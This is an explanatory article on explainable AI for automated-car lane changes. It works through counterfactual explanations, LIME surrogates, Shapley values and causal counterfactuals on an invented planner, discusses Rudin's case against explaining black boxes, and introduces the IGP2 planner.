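# Explaining why an automated car changed lanes: counterfactual explanations and surrogate models

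## How an automated car decides to change lanes, and two ways to explain it

In an automated car, software decides when to change lanes. A passenger who feels the car move left may ask why, but the software often provides no ready explanation that a person would understand. The field of explainable AI develops methods for reconstructing such explanations, and two families of these methods suit lane changes. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the car to stay in its lane. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate the decisions of a complex one.

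Suppose an automated car, which the field calls the ego vehicle, is driving on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 1 m/s². In the left lane, a third car is 40 m behind the ego vehicle and travelling at 35 m/s. The ego vehicle moves left. Staying in its lane at the same speed would have shrunk the gap to the car ahead by 28 m in four seconds if that car had kept braking, or by 20 m if its driver had stopped braking immediately. The car on the left needs eight seconds to close its 40 m gap, unless its driver slows down to make room. Whether the move was sensible depends on what the other two drivers were about to do, which a photograph of the scene can't show.

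### From the sensors to the steering

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides automated driving into perception, localization, planning and control. Perception finds the road and the objects on it, localization works out where the ego vehicle is, planning chooses the manoeuvre and the path, and control carries out the planned motion. The planner relies on a forecast of what other road users will do next. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) treats forecasting and planning as one component.

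| Stage | Product in the example scene | What a log could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and localization | One car ahead at 25 m/s, one car 40 m behind on the left at 35 m/s | Object list, map, the ego vehicle's position and speed |
| Forecast | An expected path for each of the two cars | The expected paths, with probabilities if the software computes several |
| Planner | "Move left", and a path with speeds | Candidate paths, the chosen path, failed safety checks |
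| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | The commands and the car's response |

*Lane Change design*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, describes the planner step by step. The software first sorts the other vehicles into four groups: those ahead in the target lane, those coming up behind in the target lane, those ahead in the current lane, and the rest. It then generates candidate paths, each with a preparation phase in the old lane followed by a phase in which the car crosses over. The length of the preparation phase is speed × time + ½ × acceleration × time², so four seconds at a steady 30 m/s takes 120 m. If one candidate is not enough, the software varies the preparation time, the forward acceleration or the sideways acceleration. A candidate must be valid, which means roughly that the road has room for it, and safe, which includes a collision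 check against the forecasts for surrounding vehicles. The software keeps checking safety during the manoeuvre, and the car can abort. In the example scene, every candidate might fail if the car on the left is forecast to stay at 35 m/s, but one might pass if that car is forecast to slow down.

According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the planner passes on a chosen path that is usually 10 seconds long, with a point every tenth of a second. Autoware also publishes "planning factors", the reasons for the car's current behaviour, such as the position of an obstacle that makes it stop. An engineer can use a log of these factors to identify an object that mattered, but not to tell how different that object would have to be for the car to do something else, or whether the same pattern holds in other traffic. Counterfactual explanations are used to find that threshold, and surrogate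 models to find the pattern.

### What the design leaves open to inspection

A modular system keeps the forecast as a separate piece of data that the planner reads. Autoware works this way by default, with a rule-based planner, and offers a learned planner as an option. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider the source of an error easier to trace in modular systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that Tesla used to build its software in modules "because it was so much easier to debug". But a forecasting module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason to train the whole system together.

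Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains the parts of its system together but keeps some of the intermediate outputs that a modular system would record. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that outputs explicit objects and forecasts for other road users, and a separate layer that checks every path before the car follows it. A single component, the "world decoder", produces both the forecasts and the car's own path. An engineer can read the forecasts, but Waymo's description does not establish that the path depended on them.

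A learned policy maps the observed situation directly to an action. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026), the policy picks left, keep or right every two seconds. It is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), and the reward includes a penalty for every lane change. The policy estimates the long-term reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) has the same three choices and adds a forward and a sideways acceleration, whose permitted range depends on the choice. A log of such a policy could hold the input numbers, a score for each action and the action chosen. In the example scene, it might show that "left" scored higher than "keep" but contain nothing about brakes. Unless the designers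 include forecasts in the inputs, whatever the policy has learnt about other drivers is spread through its numerical weights.

These small policies are used for research. On public roads, much larger "end-to-end" networks use the same direct mapping to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) objects that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the objection is also relevant to explanation.

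Other systems describe their plans in words. A vision-language-action model for driving, or driving VLA, takes camera images and produces text and a driving path. One example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, whose outputs include a path, a "meta-action" such as a lane change, and a written account of the reasoning. It runs in the cloud, where developers use it to train smaller models that fit in a car. Some cars on sale also use VLAs. *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade newspaper 中国汽车报, found both VLA and end-to-end systems among the popular new cars of that summer.

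The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes VLAs in which one model does everything from "dual-system" designs, in which a slow language model reasons and a fast planner drives. Waymo's cars resemble the dual-system type. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses them to give hints to the rest of the system. With either type, the log may contain a sentence that seems to tell the passenger why the car changed lanes, but a model can produce both a reason and a path without using the reason to choose the path.

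### Two kinds of answer

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) defines a counterfactual explanation as an answer to the question of how a model's input could change so that the model makes a different decision. The changed input should stay as close as possible to the original and differ in few features. For the example scene, using invented, illustrative numbers, a counterfactual explanation might be, "Had the car ahead been doing a steady 28 m/s, the ego vehicle would have stayed in its lane." A surrogate model instead gives a rule, such as "If the car ahead is at least 3 m/s slower, and the nearest car behind on the left is more than 30 m away, the system moves left."

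Both sentences describe the decision boundary, the set of situations at which the model switches from one decision to another. The counterfactual gives one point on the other side of the boundary, near the actual scene, while the rule approximates the whole boundary.

Researchers can test what would have happened if something "had been" different in three ways. In an input edit, they change what the decision model receives, such as the speed of the car ahead, while the model stays fixed and nothing else in the scene reacts. In a re-simulation, they go back to an earlier moment, change something and run the scene again with the other vehicles free to respond. (Waymo compares using plain recordings to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the ego vehicle.) In forecast replacement, they leave the scene as it was, change the forecast inside the system and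 run the planner again. These methods can give different answers to what sounds like the same question. For example, if researchers edit out the braking, the third car is still 40 m behind, but if they restart the scene ten seconds earlier without the braking, the third car may end up level with the ego vehicle, making a move to the left impossible.

Some studies instead report an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its share in a decision. One way to compute these scores is with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against reading importance scores as causal, because researchers can often change the scores without changing the model's output.

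A counterfactual explanation is local, meaning it concerns a single decision. Surrogates are more often global, covering the model's whole behaviour, though researchers can also fit one to just the situations that resemble the scene in question.

A surrogate's quality depends first on its fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, its output matches that of the model it imitates. A surrogate that agrees with the planner on 95 of 100 decisions has a fidelity of 95 per cent. This figure can be misleading when lane changes are rare. If the planner changed lanes in only five of those 100 cases, a surrogate that always outputs "stay" would also score 95 per cent.

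Faithfulness is a harder standard than plausibility, and it applies to every kind of explanation. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision, while a plausible one only has to sound right to a person, whether or not it is true. According to Autoware's documentation, its lane-change module starts when the car is not in the lane that its route prefers. If the car moved left for that reason, to be ready for a fork in the road, most passengers would still accept the false explanation that it moved "to get past the slow car". A surrogate that used only speeds and gaps might give the same false reason and still reach high fidelity, if slow cars and forks happened to coincide in its data. Kuznietsov and colleagues concede that it is difficult to quantify how faithfully surrogates represent the models they stand for.

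### Recordings and a simulator

Researchers seldom have access to a commercial planner, so much of the evidence comes from public data. The highD dataset contains vehicle tracks from drone video of German motorways, and NGSIM, a US government dataset, contains tracks from cameras overlooking American highways. Both record human drivers, so they include no planner logs or stored forecasts. *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates models of why people change lanes from models of how an automated vehicle should do so. However, the two kinds of model share some inputs. One model in the survey uses the speeds and distances of the vehicles ahead to judge whether there is an incentive to change lanes, and those of the vehicles behind in the neighbouring lanes to judge whether it is safe. The example scene uses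 the same quantities.

highway-env is a simple traffic simulator in which researchers train and test driving policies; *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls its highway scene a standard benchmark. In the version that *BXRL* (2026) describes, the ego vehicle shares four lanes with fifty others and has five actions: left, idle, right, faster and slower. The reward favours avoiding collisions, driving fast and keeping right. Its speed term is zero at 20 m/s or below and full at 30 m/s, so an ego vehicle that drops to 25 m/s behind a slower car loses half of it, while each lane to the left costs a third of the keep-right term. Since the reward is public, researchers know what the policy was trained to prefer, which they could not say of a human driver.

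The simulated traffic is less lifelike. The other vehicles follow fixed formulas, and in the set-up of *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) they react to the ego vehicle only once it has entered their lane, so none of them slows down when it signals. Re-simulating the example scene under those rules would therefore leave out a driver slowing to make room, which the lane change may have depended on.

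### Who is asking

The passenger wants one sentence, in everyday terms, that explains a single move soon after it happens. Gajcin and Dusparic recommend counterfactuals for non-experts partly because they use high-level terms and change few things. But a passenger has almost no way to check the explanation, so a plausible falsehood would reassure them as well as the truth would.

An engineer needs to find which part of the system caused a fault. If the ego vehicle cut in too close to the car on the left, perception may have mismeasured the gap, the forecast may have wrongly predicted that the other car would yield, or the planner may have allowed too small a margin. Each of these needs a different repair. The engineer also needs to know whether the fault will recur, which requires a global explanation with high fidelity in the kind of scene where the fault occurred.

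Atakishiyev and colleagues say the question for a crash investigator is whether an inappropriate decision by the car was the actual cause. Answering it requires a faithful account of a single decision, with evidence that someone outside the company can check. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system traceable if an external auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output, and by their definition a system that relies on a black box is not traceable. If the car uses a learned policy, the investigator may have little more than a record of the inputs and what the car did.

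## What can be recovered in theory from inputs and decisions

Suppose an investigator has a record of the planner's inputs and decisions and a working copy of its software. She can run the copy with other speeds and gaps and note each decision. Most counterfactual and surrogate methods need no more access than that. One way to find out how much they recover is to try them on an invented planner whose rule is known and compare their answers with that rule.

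### A planner with two conditions

The invented planner uses four inputs from the example scene:

- v, the speed of the car ahead, in m/s
- a, the acceleration of the car ahead, in m/s² (negative when it brakes)
- g, the gap to the car behind in the left lane, in metres
- c, the speed at which that car is closing the gap, in m/s

It forecasts that the car ahead will be travelling at v + 5a in five seconds, and that the rear gap will be g − 3c in three seconds. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, it moves left if two conditions hold:

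30 − (v + 5a) ≥ 6

g − 3c ≥ 20

For the ego vehicle to move left, the car ahead must be forecast to be at least 6 m/s slower than it, and the forecast rear gap must be at least 20 m. In the example scene, v is 25, a is −1, g is 40 and c is 5. The forecast speed of the car ahead is 20 m/s, which is 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, and the forecast rear gap is 25 m. Both conditions hold, so the ego vehicle moves left. Any one of four changes would have kept it in its lane.

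| Single change | Value in the scene | The car stays if the value is | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes less (a) | −1 m/s² | above −0.2 m/s² | 0.8 |
| The car ahead is faster (v) | 25 m/s | above 29 m/s | 4 |
| The car behind is nearer (g) | 40 m | below 35 m | 5 |
| The car behind is closing faster (c) | 5 m/s | above 6.67 m/s | 1.67 |

Each of the four reasons passes the ordinary test for a cause, since the decision would have been different without it, so the test cannot single out one as "the" reason. It would be true to tell a passenger either "because the car ahead was braking" or "because the car behind was far enough away". A method that reports only one reason must rank the changes by size, and there is no natural way to compare metres with metres per second squared.

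### The nearest scene with a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned "the smallest change" into a search that a computer can run. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the list of inputs in the actual scene, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered list x′, y′ is the output the researcher wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two lists. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a wrong output counts. The researcher raises λ in steps, leaving the model unchanged, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Standard search methods follow the slope of f, so they need an output that varies smoothly, such as a score for "left". The invented planner outputs only "left" or "stay", which gives no slope to follow, so a researcher without a score would have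 to search by trial and error.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs k. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of input k from its median across a data set. Changing an input that varies a lot in ordinary traffic adds little to the sum. Adding absolute differences also tends to give answers that change few inputs, while adding squared differences tends to spread the change across several. On the raw numbers of the example scene, absolute differences give a single change, to the braking. Squared differences give "had the car ahead been 0.15 m/s faster and braked 0.77 m/s² less", which is nearer to the original scene by that measure but a worse explanation.

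The weights can also change the explanation, even when the planner, the decision and the scene stay the same. Without weights, the smallest change in the table is the 0.8 for braking, but only because accelerations have small numerical values. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the median absolute deviation is 0.4 m/s² for a, 2.5 m/s for v, 2 m/s for c and 20 m for g. The distances become 2.0 for braking, 1.6 for the speed of the car ahead, 0.83 for the closing speed and 0.25 for the gap, so the explanation is now about the gap. In denser traffic, where gaps might vary by only 5 m, the distance for the gap rises to 1.0, and the explanation is about the closing speed instead.

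Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With squared, unweighted distances, and race held to its two permitted values, the search gave one student a counterfactual grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6. With the weighted absolute distance, it changed no grade averages and mostly changed exam scores. They call the weighted distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject, and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of the single nearest one. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged is not evidence that the input was irrelevant. In the example scene, "had the gap been under 35 m" doesn't mean that the braking played no part.

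A counterfactual close to the real input may also describe a situation that could not happen. Image classifiers are known to change their output after pixel changes that a person can barely see. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for such changes is the same as searching for a counterfactual, and that the altered images seem to fall slightly outside the range of real ones. If a planner takes speeds and gaps as inputs, a researcher can rule out most impossible counterfactuals by limiting those values. But if a driving policy works from camera images, the nearest counterfactual may be a faint pattern on the tarmac, which would not help a passenger understand the decision.

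*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) lets the user assign a penalty to each change, so that the search finds the relevant ones first. In its example, a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. "You would have had no warning if you were not male" is true but useless, so an infinite penalty on changing sex excludes it. An investigator who wants to know whether the driver behind contributed to a crash could give changes to that driver's behaviour a low penalty. This is a reasonable way to choose among the four rows of the table, but the choice then comes from the investigator's purpose and not from the planner.

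### A straight line through a yes-or-no decision

A surrogate describes how the decision varies around the scene. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is a widely used recipe for building one around a single case. The researcher makes many altered versions of the case, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the versions that resemble the original, and fits a simple model h to the results. The h that LIME reports is the one that minimises

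Σ π(z) · (f(z) − h(z′))² + Ω(h)

The sum runs over the altered cases z. For each case, f(z) is the original model's output and h(z′) is the surrogate's output, where z′ is a simplified description of z, usually a list of which features are present. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between z and the original case x, and σ (sigma) sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(h) penalizes complexity. In the published experiments it is infinite for any formula with more than a set number of features, so LIME returns a short list of features with a number for each.

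A simplified version of the method, applied to the invented planner, shows why the choice of σ matters a great deal. This version holds v, a and c at their values in the scene, varies only the gap g, evenly over some range, and counts "left" as 1 and "stay" as 0. The decision is then a step function of g, equal to 0 below 35 m and 1 from 35 m up. An unweighted straight line fitted to these decisions has slope 6p(1 − p)/W, where W is the width of the range in metres and p is the share of the range above 35 m.

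| Gaps sampled | Slope of the line, per metre | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 36–44 m | 0 | 100% |
| 30–50 m | about 0.056 | about 97% |
| 20–60 m | about 0.035 | about 96% |

All three ranges are centred on the actual gap of 40 m. The line fitted to the narrowest range, 36–44 m, is flat, which implies that the gap has no influence on the decision. Over the 30–50 m range, each extra metre raises the line by 0.056 towards "left", and over the widest range by about a third less. None of these slopes describes the planner, in which an extra metre makes a difference only at 35 m. The fidelity column counts a line as "left" wherever it is above one half. Fidelity is highest for the flat line, because the planner moves left everywhere between 36 and 44 m. An engineer who picked the surrogate with the highest fidelity would conclude that the gap to the car behind had played no part in the lane change.

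Wachter and colleagues drew a similar picture of a wavy curve with straight lines fitted to it over different ranges around one point. The lines sloped up for some ranges and down for others. They then used the lines to look for an input that would lower the score to −10. The tightest fit led to an input whose true score was 91.5. They drew the curve to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. They also concede that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

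Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They propose measuring how well the line fits the altered cases and reporting the result. This would expose a bad fit over 20–60 m, but it would show no problem over 36–44 m, where the line fits without error. How much LIME's answers vary on actual lane-change data has to be measured, as discussed in "Simpler models fitted to lane-change decisions".

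### Why a large score need not mean a decisive input

The Shapley value, the game-theory method for dividing a joint result, also gives each input a number. It starts with every input at a default value, switches the inputs one at a time to their values in the actual scene, and records how much the output moves at each switch. Because the result can depend on the order, it takes the average over all orders:

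φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ (F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B))

φᵢ (phi) is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, and n! is the number of orders in which they can be switched. The sum runs over those orders. B is the group of inputs already switched when the turn of input i comes, and F(B) is the model's output when only the inputs in B have their actual values. The invented planner has four inputs and so 24 orders. With dozens of inputs nobody can go through them all, and SHAP, the popular software version, takes a sample.

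One possible default is light traffic, with the car ahead at a steady 30 m/s and the car behind 60 m back and not closing. Changing only the speed of the car ahead to its actual 25 m/s makes it 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, which is not enough to cause a lane change. Changing only its acceleration to −1 m/s² is not enough either. The planner moves left once both have their actual values, so each scores ½. The rear gap and closing speed score 0, even though a rear gap of 34 m would have kept the ego vehicle in its lane. If the default is instead heavier traffic, with the car behind only 20 m back and closing at 5 m/s, the speed and acceleration of the car ahead and the rear gap score ⅓ each.

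Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that importance scores are poorly suited to explaining decisions. In one of their examples, three yes-or-no features A₁, A₂ and A₃ all have the value 1, and the system acts if A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The Shapley values for that sum are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ has the largest score even though it cannot affect the decision. A₃ adds to the sum only when A₁ or A₂ is 1, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold without it.

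Computing the scores for the decision instead of the sum gives ½, ½ and 0, which is correct about A₃. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a different rule, under which the system acts only if A₁ and A₂ are both present, produces the same scores. Under the original rule, a person would have to change both features to reverse the decision, while under the new one changing either is enough. Under a third rule, changing A₃ alone would reverse the decision, but the scores are still ½, ½ and 0 because A₃'s positive and negative effects cancel out in the average.

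They also tested the argument on data from an American peer-to-peer lender, with a simulated system that refused any loan whose estimated risk of default was above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval. When they lowered that limit by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both, but the two importance scores stayed at ½.

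The argument shows that scores should not be read as instructions for changing a decision. It gives weaker support to the kind of counterfactual that Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose, which also replaces inputs with preset values. With the light-traffic default, their method would report that changing either the speed of the car ahead or its braking could reverse the lane change. It would miss the rear gap, as the Shapley value does, because 60 m is on the safe side of the 35 m threshold. In their loan data, switching the preset values from averages to values typical of similar applicants cut the number of explanations for that same applicant from fifteen to one. A search over all possible values, like the one Wachter and colleagues describe, does find the 35 m threshold, though it requires choosing a distance measure.

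### Three ways to ask what would have happened

All the tests so far have edited the software's inputs. They show what other data would have made the software decide differently at that instant, but people who ask why a car changed lanes are often asking about the road.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl computes counterfactuals about the world in three steps. They require a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each thing in the scene depends on other things and on background conditions, such as the patience of the driver behind. The first step, abduction, uses the evidence to work out which background conditions were probably present. The next, action, overwrites one equation with the value under test. The last, prediction, runs the altered equations with the background conditions left as they were. In symbols,

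P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · 1(Yₓ(u) = y)

The left side is the probability that the outcome Y would have been y if the altered quantity had been x, given the evidence e of what actually happened. On the right, u is one possible set of background conditions, and P(u | e) is its probability given the evidence. Yₓ(u) is the outcome the altered equations give for those conditions. The last term is 1 if that outcome is y and 0 otherwise.

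An input edit can skip abduction if the planner has no hidden memory and no randomness, because the copy of the software already contains everything that affected the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that causes are easier to establish inside a computer system than in nature because one can change the input and observe the result. But an input edit treats the inputs as independent of one another. For example, if a researcher edits only the ego vehicle's speed of 30 m/s in the planner's first condition, the car stays in its lane at any speed below 26 m/s. However, slowing the ego vehicle also makes the car behind close in faster. If the researcher adjusts the closing speed to match, the car stays in its lane at any speed below about 28.3 m/s. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this "naive" assumption and defend it partly on the ground that people use counterfactuals to look for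 errors in their data. That defence also applies well to a faulty sensor, which can get one distance wrong and everything else right.

Re-simulation answers the question about the road, and it can give the opposite result to an input edit. Suppose the car behind had been doing 38 m/s instead of 35. As an input edit, this raises the closing speed to 8 m/s and shrinks the forecast gap to 16 m, so the ego vehicle stays in its lane. A re-simulation might instead start the change 25 seconds earlier. If both cars had held their speeds until the decision, the faster one was 165 m behind at that point. At 38 m/s, it gains 200 m on the ego vehicle and passes it before the decision. With nobody else behind in the left lane, the ego vehicle moves left. Both answers are correct, and they differ only because the change begins at different times. A re-simulation needs all three of Pearl's steps, and abduction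 is the hard one, because no sensor records whether the driver behind would have slowed down for a different ego vehicle.

Forecast replacement tests whether a decision depended on the software's forecast. In the invented planner, replacing the forecast that the car ahead will be doing 20 m/s with one that it will still be doing 25 m/s keeps the automated car in its lane. Editing the braking out of the input has the same effect here, because the planner uses the braking only to make that forecast. If the planner also treated brake lights as a hazard, editing the input would change both the forecast and the hazard, while forecast replacement would change only the forecast. The method requires a separate forecast, which a learned policy may lack.

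A counterfactual can also change the task while leaving the scene and the forecasts alone. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) look for the smallest change to a planning problem (its starting state, the available actions or the goal) that makes a desired kind of plan possible. They also define a stricter version, in which every valid plan must be of that kind. For a lane change, the first version finds a change that would have let the planner stay in its lane, and the stricter version finds one that would have forced it to. Their results apply to problems made up of true-or-false facts, so they do not directly cover speeds and gaps, but they address a weakness of input edits, which can miss the goal behind a decision. If the ego vehicle moved left because its route forks in two kilometres, a search that only edits the other cars will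 still find some speed or gap at which it stays in its lane, and the explanation won't mention the fork. Gajcin and Dusparic likewise argue that a definition of counterfactuals designed for classifiers doesn't carry over to agents that act in sequence towards goals.

### Two planners that no outside test can separate

The planner described so far forecasts that the car behind will hold its speed. Call it the constant-speed planner. A different company builds a "give-way" planner, which forecasts that the driver behind will ease off and leave 10 m more room. Its designers are also more cautious and require a forecast gap of 30 m instead of 20. The condition for the rear gap becomes

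g − 3c + 10 ≥ 30

Subtracting 10 from each side gives the constant-speed planner's condition, so the two planners make the same decision for every combination of inputs. In the example scene, one forecasts a gap of 25 m and the other a gap of 35 m, and both move left.

Every method in this section that uses only inputs and decisions must therefore give the same result for both planners. The nearest counterfactuals, LIME lines, Shapley values and any fitted decision tree all match. More data would not help, because the planners make the same decision on every input. The same would be true if the forecast and the required gap were both raised by some amount other than 10 m, even one that varies from scene to scene. If the company published its required gap of 20 m, the decisions would show whether each forecast was above or below 20 m, but not its exact value.

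This may not matter to a passenger, but it can be dangerous for an engineer. The two planners would have identical safety records until one of them was changed. Suppose a review finds the give-way planner's 30 m requirement excessive and lowers it to 20 m, without anyone noticing the optimistic forecast. The planner will then move left even when the car behind would be only 10 m away if it held its speed. If the review instead corrects the forecast and keeps the 30 m requirement, the planner becomes more cautious, and the car stays in its lane in the example scene.

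In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine what it wants, because many combinations of preferences and decision procedures produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, an agent that pursues a goal perfectly acts just like one that has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for achieving it. They also showed that the simplest combination isn't reliably the right one. The give-way planner is a small case of the same problem, with a forecast in place of the decision procedure and a safety margin in place of the preferences.

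An investigator can inspect software directly, whereas an observer of people has to add outside assumptions. A log that stores the forecast gap would show whether it was 25 m or 35 m, which would distinguish the two planners if the planner used the stored number. Replacing the forecast also tests whether the planner uses it. If the investigator inserts a forecast gap of 25 m, the constant-speed planner moves left while the give-way planner stays in its lane. Reading the source code would also distinguish them. A record of the planned path might help if the planner chooses its speed according to the forecast gap, but the investigator would have to know how it converts a gap into a speed. Otherwise, the same trade-off could return in another form. "Simulation studies that re-run the scene" covers planners whose forecasts researchers can read.

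Even a complete view of the software would not show what the driver behind would really have done. Oh and Jin (2026) make this point about machine learning in science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model may predict outcomes accurately, and an explanation may describe the model faithfully, even though the world works differently. In their view, showing that the model matches the world requires something beyond the model and its explanation, such as an independent theory or an experiment on the system being modelled. For the lane change, this would be evidence about how drivers respond when a car moves in ahead of them.

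### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using surrogates for high-stakes decisions because a surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no grounds for trusting any of its explanations.

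Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can agree with the model and still use different features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race influenced the fitted model's output, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a surrogate could pick up race even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Likewise, someone who used the give-way planner to explain the constant-speed planner would have a fidelity of 100 per cent and still make the wrong forecast.

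Rudin proposes building models that people can read instead. She disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities. A model with three if-then rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, and readable results helped her team find and correct errors in the data. She suggests a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

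In the lane-change example, speeds and gaps are the kind of meaningful quantities Rudin has in mind, and the invented planner is a readable model. Turning camera images into speeds and gaps is a different task. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them. Her example applications include computer vision, but a network that drives from raw images must also forecast and plan, so success in vision alone would not establish that a readable model could match that network.

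Those who defend explanations after the fact mostly accept that surrogates are inexact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to the simplified models scientists use, which are false but still informative as long as users know where they differ from the original. That is a fair answer to the 90 per cent argument. An engineer explaining a past lane change already knows what the planner did, so she can discard any surrogate that disagrees with it in that scene and measure how closely the others match it in similar scenes.

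Checking the surrogate's decisions is a weaker answer to the objection about features, because it will not reveal that the surrogate used different features to reach them. The best reply to this objection is to treat the surrogate as a source of suspicions to test. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and anyone could confirm this by looking at the training data. Rudin herself grants that an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the fault in a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images. Oh and Jin allow a similar use in science, where a faithful explanation of a model can supply candidate hypotheses as long as outside evidence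 supports them.

Models that look interpretable also need testing. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that models presented as inherently interpretable have often turned out to give unfaithful explanations. The standard example is attention, the numbers inside a language model that seem to show which words it relied on.

Rudin's remedy of using a readable model would let an investigator tell the two planners apart only if the model kept its forecast as a separate quantity. A company could train a small decision tree directly on speeds and gaps and get the rule "move left if g − 3c is at least 20". An investigator could read the whole tree and check it against every decision, but would find no explicit forecast of what the car behind would do.

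## Simulation studies that re-run the scene

IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning) is a planner that keeps its forecasts as separate, readable data. Stefano Albrecht and colleagues published it in 2021. It runs in a simulator, so researchers can return to an earlier moment, change something and see what the planner does. Three methods for explaining its decisions, XAVI, CEMA and AXIS, followed between 2022 and 2025, and all use the same lane change as a test case.

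In that scene, the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, and its goal is straight ahead. Another car, vehicle 1, cuts in from the left lane and slows down before a junction. The ego vehicle moves left and passes it. This "cut-in scene" is simpler than the motorway example because no car is coming up from behind in the left lane and the cars travel at town speeds of 10 m/s (36 km/h) or less.

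### How IGP2 reaches a decision

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes IGP2 as working in two phases. The first is goal recognition. IGP2 considers a few places each nearby car might be heading and gives each place a probability, based on how well the car's behaviour so far fits that of a sensible driver going there. A driver going straight on has little reason to slow down before a junction, so when vehicle 1 slows, IGP2 raises the probability that it will turn right. IGP2 then forecasts one or more paths to each goal, again with probabilities.

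The second phase is a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible drives and keeps score. Each simulated drive has three steps:

1. IGP2 draws a goal and a path at random for every other vehicle, using the forecast probabilities, and fixes them for the rest of that drive.
2. It picks manoeuvres for the ego vehicle one after another, guided by how well each has scored so far. The options include continuing, changing lanes, taking an exit and stopping.
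3. When the ego vehicle reaches its goal, crashes or runs out of steps, IGP2 computes a reward and uses it to update the score of every manoeuvre in the sequence.

The reward is a weighted sum of terms for the time taken to reach the goal, the smoothness of the ride and any collision. After a set number of drives, IGP2 follows the sequence with the best score. The sequences usually have at most four manoeuvres.

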